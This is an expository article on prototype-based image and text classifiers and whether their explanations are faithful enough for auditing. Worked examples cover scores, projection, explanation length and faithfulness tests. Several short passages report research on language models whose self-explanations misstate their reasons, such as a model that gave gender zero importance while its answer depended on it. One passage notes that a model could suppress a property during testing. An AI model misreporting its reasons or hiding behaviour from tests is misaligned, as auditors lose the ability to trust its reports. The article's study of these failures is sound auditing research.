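# Are prototype-based explanations faithful enough for auditing model behavior?

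## How a prototype network decides and explains

A prototype network stores typical cases from its training data and scores how closely each new input matches them. It explains a decision by displaying the best-matching cases with their scores. For instance, a photograph gets the label "red-bellied woodpecker" because the bird's head scores high against a woodpecker's head from the training set. Such explanations appeal to auditors, who check what a model relies on, including faults that its builders did not report. If the displayed examples really drive the decision, an auditor can notice that one supposed bird part is a patch of sky. Researchers dispute how far the examples do drive the decision, and much of the dispute concerns details of how the network computes its scores.

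### From case-based reasoning to neural networks

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding similar problems that someone has already solved. In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) trace the approach to studies of human decision-making, including field studies of experienced firefighters, who match a new situation to a typical case and take the action that usually works there. Their model sorts data into clusters and describes each cluster by one real observation, the prototype, and a list of the features that matter for that cluster. In a toy dataset of cartoon faces, the prototype of one cluster is a green square face, and the listed features are color and shape. Most later prototype networks dropped the list and show only the example, so the viewer has to work out which of its properties mattered.

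The Bayesian case model needed features defined by a person. Photographs come as raw pixels, and two pictures of the same bird can differ in nearly all of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, therefore moved the comparison inside a neural network. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector, a point in latent space. A prototype layer computes the squared distance from that point to each learned prototype, and a final layer weights the distances into class scores. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixel values to 40 numbers. With 15 prototypes, the network reached 99.22% accuracy on test images, against 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar design.

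A prototype in this network is a list of 40 numbers, so Li and colleagues trained a decoder to turn it into an image that people can look at. They also added penalties that keep prototypes and encoded training images close together. This worked for digits, but the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural photographs, according to *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). That paper instead proposed the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which has no decoder. Each ProtoPNet prototype represents part of an image and corresponds to a patch of a training photograph. *This looks like what?*, a survey by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), counts nearly 1,400 papers published by the end of 2025 that cite ProtoPNet.

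### The ProtoPNet computation

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier, its backbone. Chen and colleagues used input images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the backbone turned each one into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. By position, each grid cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A prototype is a vector of the same length as the vector in one cell (128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version), so the network can compare the two directly. It computes the squared Euclidean distance d² between every prototype and all 49 cells, and turns each distance into a similarity score:

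score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Without ε, the formula reduces to log(1 + 1/d²). This score approaches zero as the distance grows, and when the vectors are close, each halving of the squared distance adds about 0.69. Doubling the score from 2 to 4 therefore requires the squared distance to shrink to about one eighth, not half.

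Each prototype now has a 7 by 7 map of scores, and the network keeps only the highest. The location of the best-matching cell therefore doesn't affect the decision, and neither does a second cell that matches almost as well.

A final linear layer adds the scores into a weighted total for each class. Chen and colleagues gave each class its own ten prototypes. At the start of training, a prototype's score has weight 1 in the total for its own class and −0.5 in the total for every other class. A softmax function converts the totals into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest total.

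Suppose a network distinguishes only two species, the clay-colored sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, and has a head prototype and a wing prototype for each. For a new photograph, the distances between each prototype and its best-matching cell are shown below.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Score | Added to clay-colored total | Added to Brewer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored head | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | −1.20 |
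| Clay-colored wing | 1 | 0.69 | +0.69 | −0.35 |
| Brewer's head | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.55 | +1.10 |
| Brewer's wing | 2 | 0.41 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| **Class total** | | | **2.34** | **−0.04** |

In the top row, (0.1 + 1) / 0.1 is 11, and the natural logarithm of 11 is 2.40. The softmax turns the two totals into a probability of about 92% for the clay-colored sparrow. That result depends on one prototype, the clay-colored head. Without it, the totals would be −0.06 and 1.16, and the network would predict "Brewer's sparrow".

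ProtoPNet's explanation is essentially this table with pictures. In the woodpecker example of Chen and colleagues, the bird's head scores 6.499 against one prototype of the correct class and its wing scores 4.392 against another. Under the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0015 and 0.0125. Because the class totals contain only such weighted scores, Chen and colleagues present the explanation as the network's actual reasoning, in contrast to explanations fitted to an already trained model.

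### Training and projection

Training uses only a class label for each image, without labels for parts such as heads or wings. Any parts the prototypes come to represent therefore emerge during training, which runs in three stages that can be repeated.

The opening stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the final weights stay fixed. It minimizes an ordinary classification loss plus two further terms:

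- The cluster cost takes, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its cells and any prototype of its own class, and averages this over all images. Lowering it gives every image at least one cell close to a prototype of the right class.
- The separation cost is the same average for prototypes of the other classes, with a minus sign. Lowering it pushes the closest wrong prototype away.

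After this stage, a prototype is still an arbitrary point in latent space, not tied to any image. Projection searches all training images of the prototype's class for the cell whose vector is nearest, then replaces the prototype with that vector. The prototype is now the latent vector of a specific location in a specific training image.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) explain that a network can always display the training patch nearest to a prototype, but without projection that patch may be arbitrarily far from the vector used in the calculation. They also note that the designers of ProtoPFormer, a descendant of ProtoPNet, left out projection because it lowered accuracy.

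Projection moves the prototypes, which could in principle change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move little compared with their distance from the image's cells, and if the two highest class totals are far enough apart. The required gap is 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, this gap is never below about 13.9 points, so the theorem covers only very confident predictions. It also assumes final weights of exactly 1 and 0. Measurements on one successor are more reassuring. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reports that projection left the network's accuracy on bird photographs at 82.2%, because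 the trained prototypes were already nearly identical to real patches.

The last stage freezes everything except the final weights and adds a penalty that drives the negative ones toward zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not resemble species B". Reducing the negative weights also makes an explanation easier to read, because with 200 species and ten prototypes each, every class total starts out with 1,990 negative contributions, far more than anyone will inspect. If the negative weights in the sparrow example fall to zero, the totals become 3.09 and 1.50, and the probability of the clay-colored sparrow drops from 92% to 83%. In the original design, the penalty only discourages negative weights, so small ones can remain, although Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's final weights as constrained to be positive.

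### How the pictures come about

The user of a ProtoPNet sees images and boxes, which the software makes from the 7 by 7 maps in a separate step. To show where a photograph matches a prototype, the software enlarges the map of scores to the size of the photograph, interpolating between cells, and overlays it as a heatmap. To crop the prototype's own picture, it passes the source photograph through the network, enlarges the resulting map in the same way, and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile. In a 224 by 224 image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, which would form a block about 50 pixels on a side if they lie together.

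The cropped box plays no part in the classification, which uses only vectors and distances. Both kinds of picture also rely on the assumption that a grid cell describes the pixels at its own position, and this assumption has often failed in later experiments.

### Later architectures

Many successors keep this scheme but change the measure of similarity. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, list ten prototype networks, including the original. Some use cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and some use a Gaussian density around each prototype. Citing ProtoPNeXt, a reworked ProtoPNet, as evidence, they credit the switch to cosine similarity as the main reason prototype networks reached state-of-the-art accuracy. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank patches in the same order. The rankings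 can differ when the vectors have different lengths, because length affects distance but not the angle.

Other designs change more than the measure.

**ProtoTree**, by Nauta and colleagues, replaces the sum of scores with a decision tree that has one prototype at each branching point. If the image's nearest cell is at distance d from the prototype, a share exp(−d) of the image's weight goes right and the rest goes left. A distance of 0.1 sends 90% to the right, and a distance of 2 sends only 14%. The absence of a part therefore also counts as evidence, because it sends most of the weight left. The leaves hold class probabilities, which the network averages according to the weight that reaches each leaf. A user can follow just the most probable path, which passes about eight prototypes and gives the same answer for 99.9% of test images. The whole tree for 200 bird species has about 200 prototypes,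 while ProtoPNet has 2,000.

**PIP-Net** (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses each output channel of the backbone as a prototype instead of storing prototype vectors. At every grid cell, a softmax divides a total membership of 1 among the channels. Each prototype's highest membership across the cells becomes its presence score, between 0 and 1, and the final layer adds up these scores for each class using non-negative weights. The network can abstain when no relevant prototype is present, because all class totals then stay near zero. A separate pretraining stage alters each image in two ways and trains the network to assign a patch to the same prototype in both versions. This is meant to stop one prototype from covering unlike things that happen to share a class. For example, earlier networks could learn a single "sun or dog" prototype for a class of pictures that contain either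 a sun or a dog.

**ProtoViT**, from Ma and colleagues, uses a vision transformer as its backbone. This type of network splits the image into patches and mixes information among all of them. A prototype consists of up to four pieces. The network matches each piece to a different patch by cosine similarity, requires the matched patches to be neighbors, and adds up the similarities. Training removes pieces that do not fit with the others. ProtoViT keeps projection, and it can outline the matching patches without enlarging a coarse map.

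Prototype classifiers for text work the same way. *ProtoTEx* (2022) turns a passage into an internal representation, computes its distance to each prototype, and passes the distances to a linear layer. It explains its prediction by showing the training passages closest to the most influential prototypes. In a sentiment example from *Proto-lm* (2023), the model labels a sentence "Very Positive" because it lies near prototypes of that class and far from the negative ones. Whole passages, like whole images, are coarse evidence, so *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) matches prototypes to spans within a sentence. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) call this family of models Prototypical Network-based Language Models in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*.

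All of these networks have prototypes built in, but an auditor will often have to extract prototypes from a classifier that someone else has already trained. *OPAL* (2026) describes two methods for doing this. One factorizes the classifier's final layer into part-prototypes, while the other, EPIC, passes the final channels through a learned reversible transformation. Neither alters the original model's predictions.

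### The bird dataset

Most of the evidence on prototype networks comes from images. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 deal with images and only two with text, though the survey covers only selected venues. Researchers very often use the image dataset Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with a bounding box around the bird, the locations of up to 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as the color of the belly. Prototype networks generally train without the part locations and attributes, which researchers use afterward, for example to check whether a prototype consistently matches the same body part.

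The usual split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training photographs per species. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, or about one for every three original training photographs. The training procedure adds rotated, skewed and flipped copies of these photographs.

On images cropped to the bounding box, ProtoPNet classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the test birds correctly, depending on the backbone. Adding the prototype layer lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same backbone alone, and raised it with two older backbones. Newer versions are more accurate. In 2024, Ma and colleagues reported 85.8% for ProtoViT, compared with just under 84% for the same transformer without prototypes.

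Two properties of CUB affect what an auditor can learn from such results. First, its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most of these backbones were first trained, so a backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images. Second, cropping the images removes much of the background. When Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs instead, accuracy fell by four to six points for the three backbones they tried. A bird classifier is also likely to learn shortcuts from the background, which are features such as open water that predict the species in the training photographs but are not legitimate reasons for the answer. Training only on cropped images gives a network less opportunity to learn them.

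## What faithfulness means and why prototypes are said to have it

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

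### Simulatability and completeness

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. In the paper's user tests, which collected more than 2,100 responses, people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation.

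Completeness is how much of the model's operation an explanation covers. A list of every parameter and mathematical operation would be perfectly complete, as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) points out, but people could hardly interpret it.

Suppose a classifier ignores the bird in a photograph and labels it "gull" whenever the background is open water. In the available photographs, every gull is over water and no other bird is. Three explanations of a "gull" label compare as follows.

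| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Lets a person predict the labels | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has a gull's wings and bill" | Yes | No | Yes, on these photographs | No |
| "The background is water" | Less so | Yes | Yes | No |
| A list of all weights and operations | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The explanation that cites the wings and bill predicts the network's output perfectly until a gull appears away from water, such as in a parking lot. The explanation that cites water is faithful but incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the network treats as water, which could be a color or a rippled texture.

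An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot the classifier's mistakes, although they have nothing to do with how the classifier works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions of quality.

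### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Many tests therefore change the input and record how the model's score for its answer responds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests of this kind can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They consider explanations that select input features or give each one an importance value, and compare three tests:

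- Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and measures how far the score falls. A smaller fall counts as more faithful.
- Comprehensiveness deletes the selected features instead, and a larger fall counts as more faithful.
- Infidelity uses the importance values to predict how the score will change when the input changes, and measures the squared error. A smaller error counts as more faithful.

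Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent. The score is 20 when all four are present, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on which one. In each explanation below, the two most important features count as selected.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Selected | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
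|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test because the features interact. Feature 1 adds 11 points when features 3 and 4 are present, but only 1 point when added to feature 2 alone. The values 12, 3, 2 and 1 therefore exactly match the effects of removing each feature individually, yet keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of just 1.

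Shanklin and colleagues do not attribute such disagreements to measurement error. An explanation that only names features could mean either that those features were enough for the output or that the output depended on them, and these are different claims. The evaluator has to choose which claim to test and should justify the choice by what the explanation is for.

Prototype explanations have the same ambiguity. In the earlier sparrow example, the network gave the clay-colored sparrow a probability of 92%. Without the score for the clay-colored wing, the probability would still be 79%, so the prediction did not depend on the wing. But the wing score alone would produce the same prediction, with a probability of 74%. Whether the wing was a reason for the decision therefore depends on whether the auditor is checking if it was necessary or if it was sufficient.

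### Prediction as a standard of faithfulness

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a behavioral standard: an explanation counts as faithful if people or programs that have it can better predict the model's answers in similar cases. They applied it to language models that explain their own answers. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, who differs in at most two listed features. It does so once with the explanation and once without. The resulting measure is the normalized simulatability gain:

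gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because they remove a quarter of its errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

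*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has since adopted the measure, on the grounds that nobody can directly observe a model's internal computation. Other papers use similar tests but draw more modest conclusions from them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, treats simulatability as a measure of how useful explanations are.

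The modest reading seems safer for audits, because the result depends on the choice of related inputs. Mayne and colleagues take theirs from real datasets, which keeps the cases realistic. But if a shortcut and a legitimate feature always occur together in the data, they will also occur together in the test, so the explanation about the gull's wings and bill would pass.

The predictor is another weak point. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation when they simulate another model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) say that on familiar tabular datasets, a predictor can score well just by knowing the task. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues do, partly addresses this problem.

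### Three things an auditor may want to establish

An auditor of the gull classifier might want to know why it labeled one photograph "gull", or to show whether it uses water as a shortcut.

To account for one decision, an explanation only has to be faithful for that input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose grading faithfulness instead, for example by how reliable a method is for a particular kind of input. Reliability for the relevant kind of input would be enough to account for one decision.

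One clear case is enough to show that the model uses a shortcut. The explanation only has to raise the suspicion, because the auditor can then replace the water with grass, leave the bird alone and see whether the label changes. Kim, Mun and colleagues built a system that automates this kind of check. It splits a drafted explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model, and removes or rewrites any that fail. When they used the final explanations to predict what models did in Crafter, an open-world game, 46% of the predictions were correct on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method.

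Showing that a model does not use a shortcut demands the most, because the claim covers every input, including those nobody has examined. Suppose water decides one label in 1,000. An auditor who inspects 100 random decisions then has a 90% chance of seeing no such case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need to inspect about 3,000 decisions, using an explanation method that reveals water's role every time.

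A method that loses information cannot establish that a model doesn't distinguish two inputs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows this formally for a probe p, a tool that reads the model's internal representation φ(s) of an input s. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, the representations differ too, so the model distinguishes the two inputs. If the readings are equal, the model may still distinguish them, unless the probe loses no information. Prototype pictures lose a great deal of information. For example, the same box around a gull's head could mean that the network responded to the bill or to the strip of water behind it.

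Auditors also miss shortcuts if they check only what the explanation highlights. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say which of two job applicants was good at math: Helen, who did badly on the math problems, or John, who did well. The model's answer depended partly on gender, but its own report gave gender zero importance. An audit that picks factors in proportion to their reported importance would rarely or never test gender, so the paper recommends giving factors a minimum chance of being tested regardless of their reported importance. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on safety claims about AI systems, behavioral tests can also miss a property, because a model that suppresses it during testing can behave exactly like a model without it.

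In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models that verifiably relied on artifacts planted in the training data. They tested three kinds of explanation computed after training, including one that ranks training examples. These were ineffective at detecting an artifact when the user did not know which one to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Methods that assign importance to input features could also indicate an artifact that the model did not use.

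### The argument for built-in explanations

Advocates of prototypes have a more basic objection to explaining a model after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the common practice of fitting a second, simpler model to imitate a black box. She argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would equal the black box and make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users cannot be certain which explanations to trust.

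An imitation can match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, an imitation could predict fairly accurately with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear "you will be arrested because you are black" even though the original model does not explicitly use race. Rudin suspects that the news organization ProPublica made this error when it analyzed COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

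Heatmaps computed after training are weak in a different way, because they show which part of an image the network uses but not how it uses that part. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same.

Rudin's remedy is to build models whose form people can follow, and prototype networks are the main example for images. Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, writes of the prototypes and their weighted similarities, "These explanations are the actual computations of the model". Chen and colleagues contrast this with finding, after training, the images that most strongly activate a filter in an ordinary network. Those images may look like prototypes, but the network does not use them in its computation. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*,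 make the strongest claim, that the reasoning shown is correct by design because the model and the explanation are the same function. They exempt only the step that turns internal vectors into image patches.

The argument is sound for the last part of the network, where the class totals are weighted sums of similarity scores. But the scores come from a backbone with millions of parameters, and the explanation omits all of the backbone's calculations, as Nauta and Seifert themselves note. An auditor has to rely on pictures to learn what the scores respond to. These pictures simplify the computation, so Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations applies to them too.

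Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims of being "inherently interpretable" need to be verified. Their example is attention weights, the numbers many language networks use to weight different parts of a text. Researchers considered these inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Attention weights are part of the computation too, so being part of the computation does not by itself make something a faithful explanation.

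### Five premises

An auditor who draws a conclusion about a model from a prototype explanation relies on five premises. The premises must hold for the image in question if the auditor wants to explain one decision, and for every image on which the model might use a shortcut if the auditor wants to rule that shortcut out. Showing that a model does use a shortcut requires less, since the auditor can confirm the suspicion by editing the image.

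1. The prototypes shown account for the output. The full set of scores and weights does account for ProtoPNet's class totals, but a bird classifier with 2,000 prototypes will usually display only a few. If the others contribute substantially, the auditor sees accurate scores that did not settle the decision, while a patch of water further down the list may have tipped it.

2. The example shown is the prototype used. Projection is meant to guarantee this. In a network without it, the auditor may see a wing and describe a comparison that the network never made.

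3. The highlighted region drove the score. If a grid cell does not describe the pixels at its own position, water at the edge of the photograph can raise the score while the box surrounds the bird's head, and the auditor clears a model that uses the shortcut. The reverse can also happen, when a box on the sky incriminates a model that responded to the bird.

4. The resemblance a person sees is the one the model measured. Chen and colleagues infer from a small distance between two vectors that the patches contain "a similar concept". Their own field has raised doubts about this step. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, concede that a single pair of patches can leave it unclear whether the network is comparing color or shape, and Nauta and Seifert cite an experiment in which compressing images drastically lowered ProtoPNet's scores. If the premise is false, the auditor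 can have the right patch and the right example and still give the wrong reason. The auditor may then expect the label to survive a change of lighting that in fact reverses it.

5. The reader draws the right conclusion. Even if the display is accurate in every respect, an auditor may overlook the one patch of sky among ten bird parts, or trust a wrong label because the examples beside it look convincing. An auditor may also take a handful of sensible explanations as proof that the model uses no shortcuts. In each case a faithful explanation leads to a false audit result, and no change to the network's arithmetic would prevent it.

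## Do the prototypes shown account for the prediction?

An auditor reading a prototype explanation assumes that the displayed prototypes account for the output and that each displayed example is the prototype the network used. ProtoPNet uses projection to make each example match its prototype. Several text classifiers with the same design omitted projection, and some also chose what to display using a rule that ignores half of the computation.

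### Closeness and contribution

Each prototype adds its similarity score times its weight to a class total. A prototype can therefore be very close to the input and still matter little. Suppose a sentiment classifier has two prototypes for "positive":

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 19% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 81% |

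A is the closest prototype, but B contributes about four times as much to the label. An explanation that shows only the closest prototype leaves out most of the reason for the prediction.

Koulogeorge and colleagues found that Proto-lm and ProtoTEx, which were both presented as displaying the most influential prototypes, ranked them by closeness alone, ignoring the final weights. A third model, ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical text, avoids the problem because it has one prototype per class and no final weights. The argument proves from the architecture that the wrong prototype can rank first, but it does not show how often that happens.

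Another fault in all three models is that the displayed passage plays no part in the prediction. Their prototypes are vectors with no text of their own, so the software displays the training passage with the nearest vector. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed passage in Proto-lm and ProtoTEx, using a sentiment dataset and a set of cancer research abstracts. The distance was never zero, which confirms that the passages are stand-ins, though a passage close to the prototype could still represent it well.

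### The repair and its cost

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, using no negative weights, and projecting each prototype onto the nearest training passage after training. They tested these changes on up to five tasks, with base language models ranging from BERT to Llama 2. On average, accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points for Proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx.

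Individual results vary widely around the averages. Proto-lm's gain of 9.7 points on the cancer abstracts accounts for more than half of its total improvement. With BART as its base model, ProtoTEx dropped from 77.6% to 63.1% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. With ELECTRA and Llama 2 as base models, ProtoTEx lost only about half a point on average.

Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx suffers because it doesn't assign its prototypes to classes in advance, so projection can move a prototype onto a passage from the wrong class. Its use of distances may be another reason. By their description, ProtoTEx feeds raw distances into its final layer, and a distance grows as two texts become less alike. Being closer to a prototype can then raise a class total only if the weight is negative, and the repair forbids negative weights. Ranking prototypes by weight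 times distance would also favor those least like the input. If the description is exact, ProtoTEx would need to convert its distances into similarities before the repair makes sense.

Even a successful repair leaves the encoder opaque. The encoder is the language model that turns a passage into a vector, which determines which passages lie close together. An auditor may learn that a film review got its label because it is close to one particular training review, and still not know whether the two are close because of their praise, their length or the name of an actor.

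### What removal tests can detect

*Proto-lm* (2023) offered experimental evidence that its explanations were faithful. It adapted the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests to use prototypes instead of input features. For each input, the comprehensiveness test deletes the most similar 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the prototypes, and the sufficiency test keeps only those. Both measure the percentage by which the predicted class's total falls.

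Across four tasks, removing more of the closest prototypes generally lowered the total further, and keeping more of them generally preserved more of it. Removing the least similar prototypes changed the total little, while keeping only those prototypes changed it a lot.

These results are still evidence about selection, because the tests would expose a badly misleading ranking. In the two-prototype example, removing A lowers the total by 19%, and keeping only A lowers it by 81%. Proto-lm's results suggest that closeness was a fair guide to contribution, at least for large groups of prototypes. Its weights start at the same values as ProtoPNet's, equal for all prototypes of a class, which makes such agreement more likely. But in a network with 1,000 prototypes, even the top 1% contains ten, and the people in Proto-lm's user test saw only five.

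The tests cannot detect substituted text because they manipulate the prototype vectors, while the user reads the nearest training passages. Replacing every displayed passage with a random one would change neither measure. Koulogeorge and colleagues make this objection and add that the tests would become meaningful again after projection, when passage and prototype coincide.

Proto-lm's user test suggests that irrelevant examples can mislead people. When crowd workers saw the five closest prototypes, they correctly predicted 90% of the model's outputs on a sentiment task with two labels. With randomly chosen prototypes, they correctly predicted 42%, even though a review's sentiment is usually clear from its text. The examples apparently swayed the workers whether or not the model had relied on them.

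### How many prototypes a decision needs

An explanation from a ProtoPNet for CUB typically shows about ten of the network's 2,000 prototypes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked how many prototype scores an explanation must include before the omitted ones can no longer change the prediction. They illustrate the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

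| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photo 1 | Score in photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor total** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal total** | | | **115** | **115** |

The royal beak has the highest score, 8, in both photos. An explanation that shows only the top prototype is therefore the same for both, even though the network labels one "royal" and the other "emperor".

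The remedy is to add prototypes to the explanation, from the highest score down, until the scores shown guarantee the prediction. For the first photo, the next prototype is the emperor neck patch, with a score of 3, so every hidden score must lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the belly score 3 and the royal crest scores 0. "Royal" still has the higher total, 95 to 81, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch belongs in the explanation even though it counts against the prediction, because it limits how high the hidden scores can be.

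Explanations of real networks require far longer lists of prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets and found that the average number required was 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for car models and 239 for the bird photographs in CUB. Only the digits required ten or fewer on average. In CUB, the average was 217 for photographs the network classified correctly and 352 for those it misclassified.

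The paper concludes that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading. That is a strong reading of these numbers, because the guarantee covers every combination of hidden scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A list of ten prototypes might contain everything that mattered for one bird and still fail the test. But an auditor who wants to rule out an influence from the hidden prototypes needs something like this guarantee, and few people will inspect 239 pairs of image patches for one decision.

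Explanation length depends heavily on the architecture. In their later comparison on CUB, Soria and colleagues needed an average of 314 prototypes for a newly trained ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. They attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its final layer, which has few nonzero weights and no negative ones. PIP-Net was only slightly less accurate than ProtoPNet, at 82.7% compared with 83.9%. However, the length of its explanations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38. The comparison also used unpruned networks, which started with different numbers of prototypes.

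### Negative weights and duplicates

Although ProtoPNet has many negative weights, most of them cancel out when two classes are compared at the start of training, because the prototypes of all other classes subtract the same amount from both totals. With the starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the gap between the two totals is 1.5 times the difference between the sums of each class's own prototype scores. An auditor can therefore see why one species beat another by looking at the ten prototypes for each, but the winner's ten alone are not enough.

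The last training stage ends this cancellation because it adjusts every weight separately. Suppose the 1,980 prototypes from other classes have an average score of 0.5, and their weights for two competing species differ by an average of 0.002 in the same direction. Together they would shift the gap between the species by about two points, though each would contribute too little to appear on a short list. That shift would have been enough to reverse the earlier sparrow example, where the totals without negative weights were 3.09 and 1.50.

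*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) measures how much a network relies on negative weights by dividing their number by the number of positive weights, ignoring weights within 0.001 of zero. A bird ProtoPNet starts with a ratio of 199, and a network without negative weights has a ratio of zero. The ratio counts weights but doesn't measure their contributions, so it doesn't reflect that a few large negative weights can matter more than many tiny ones.

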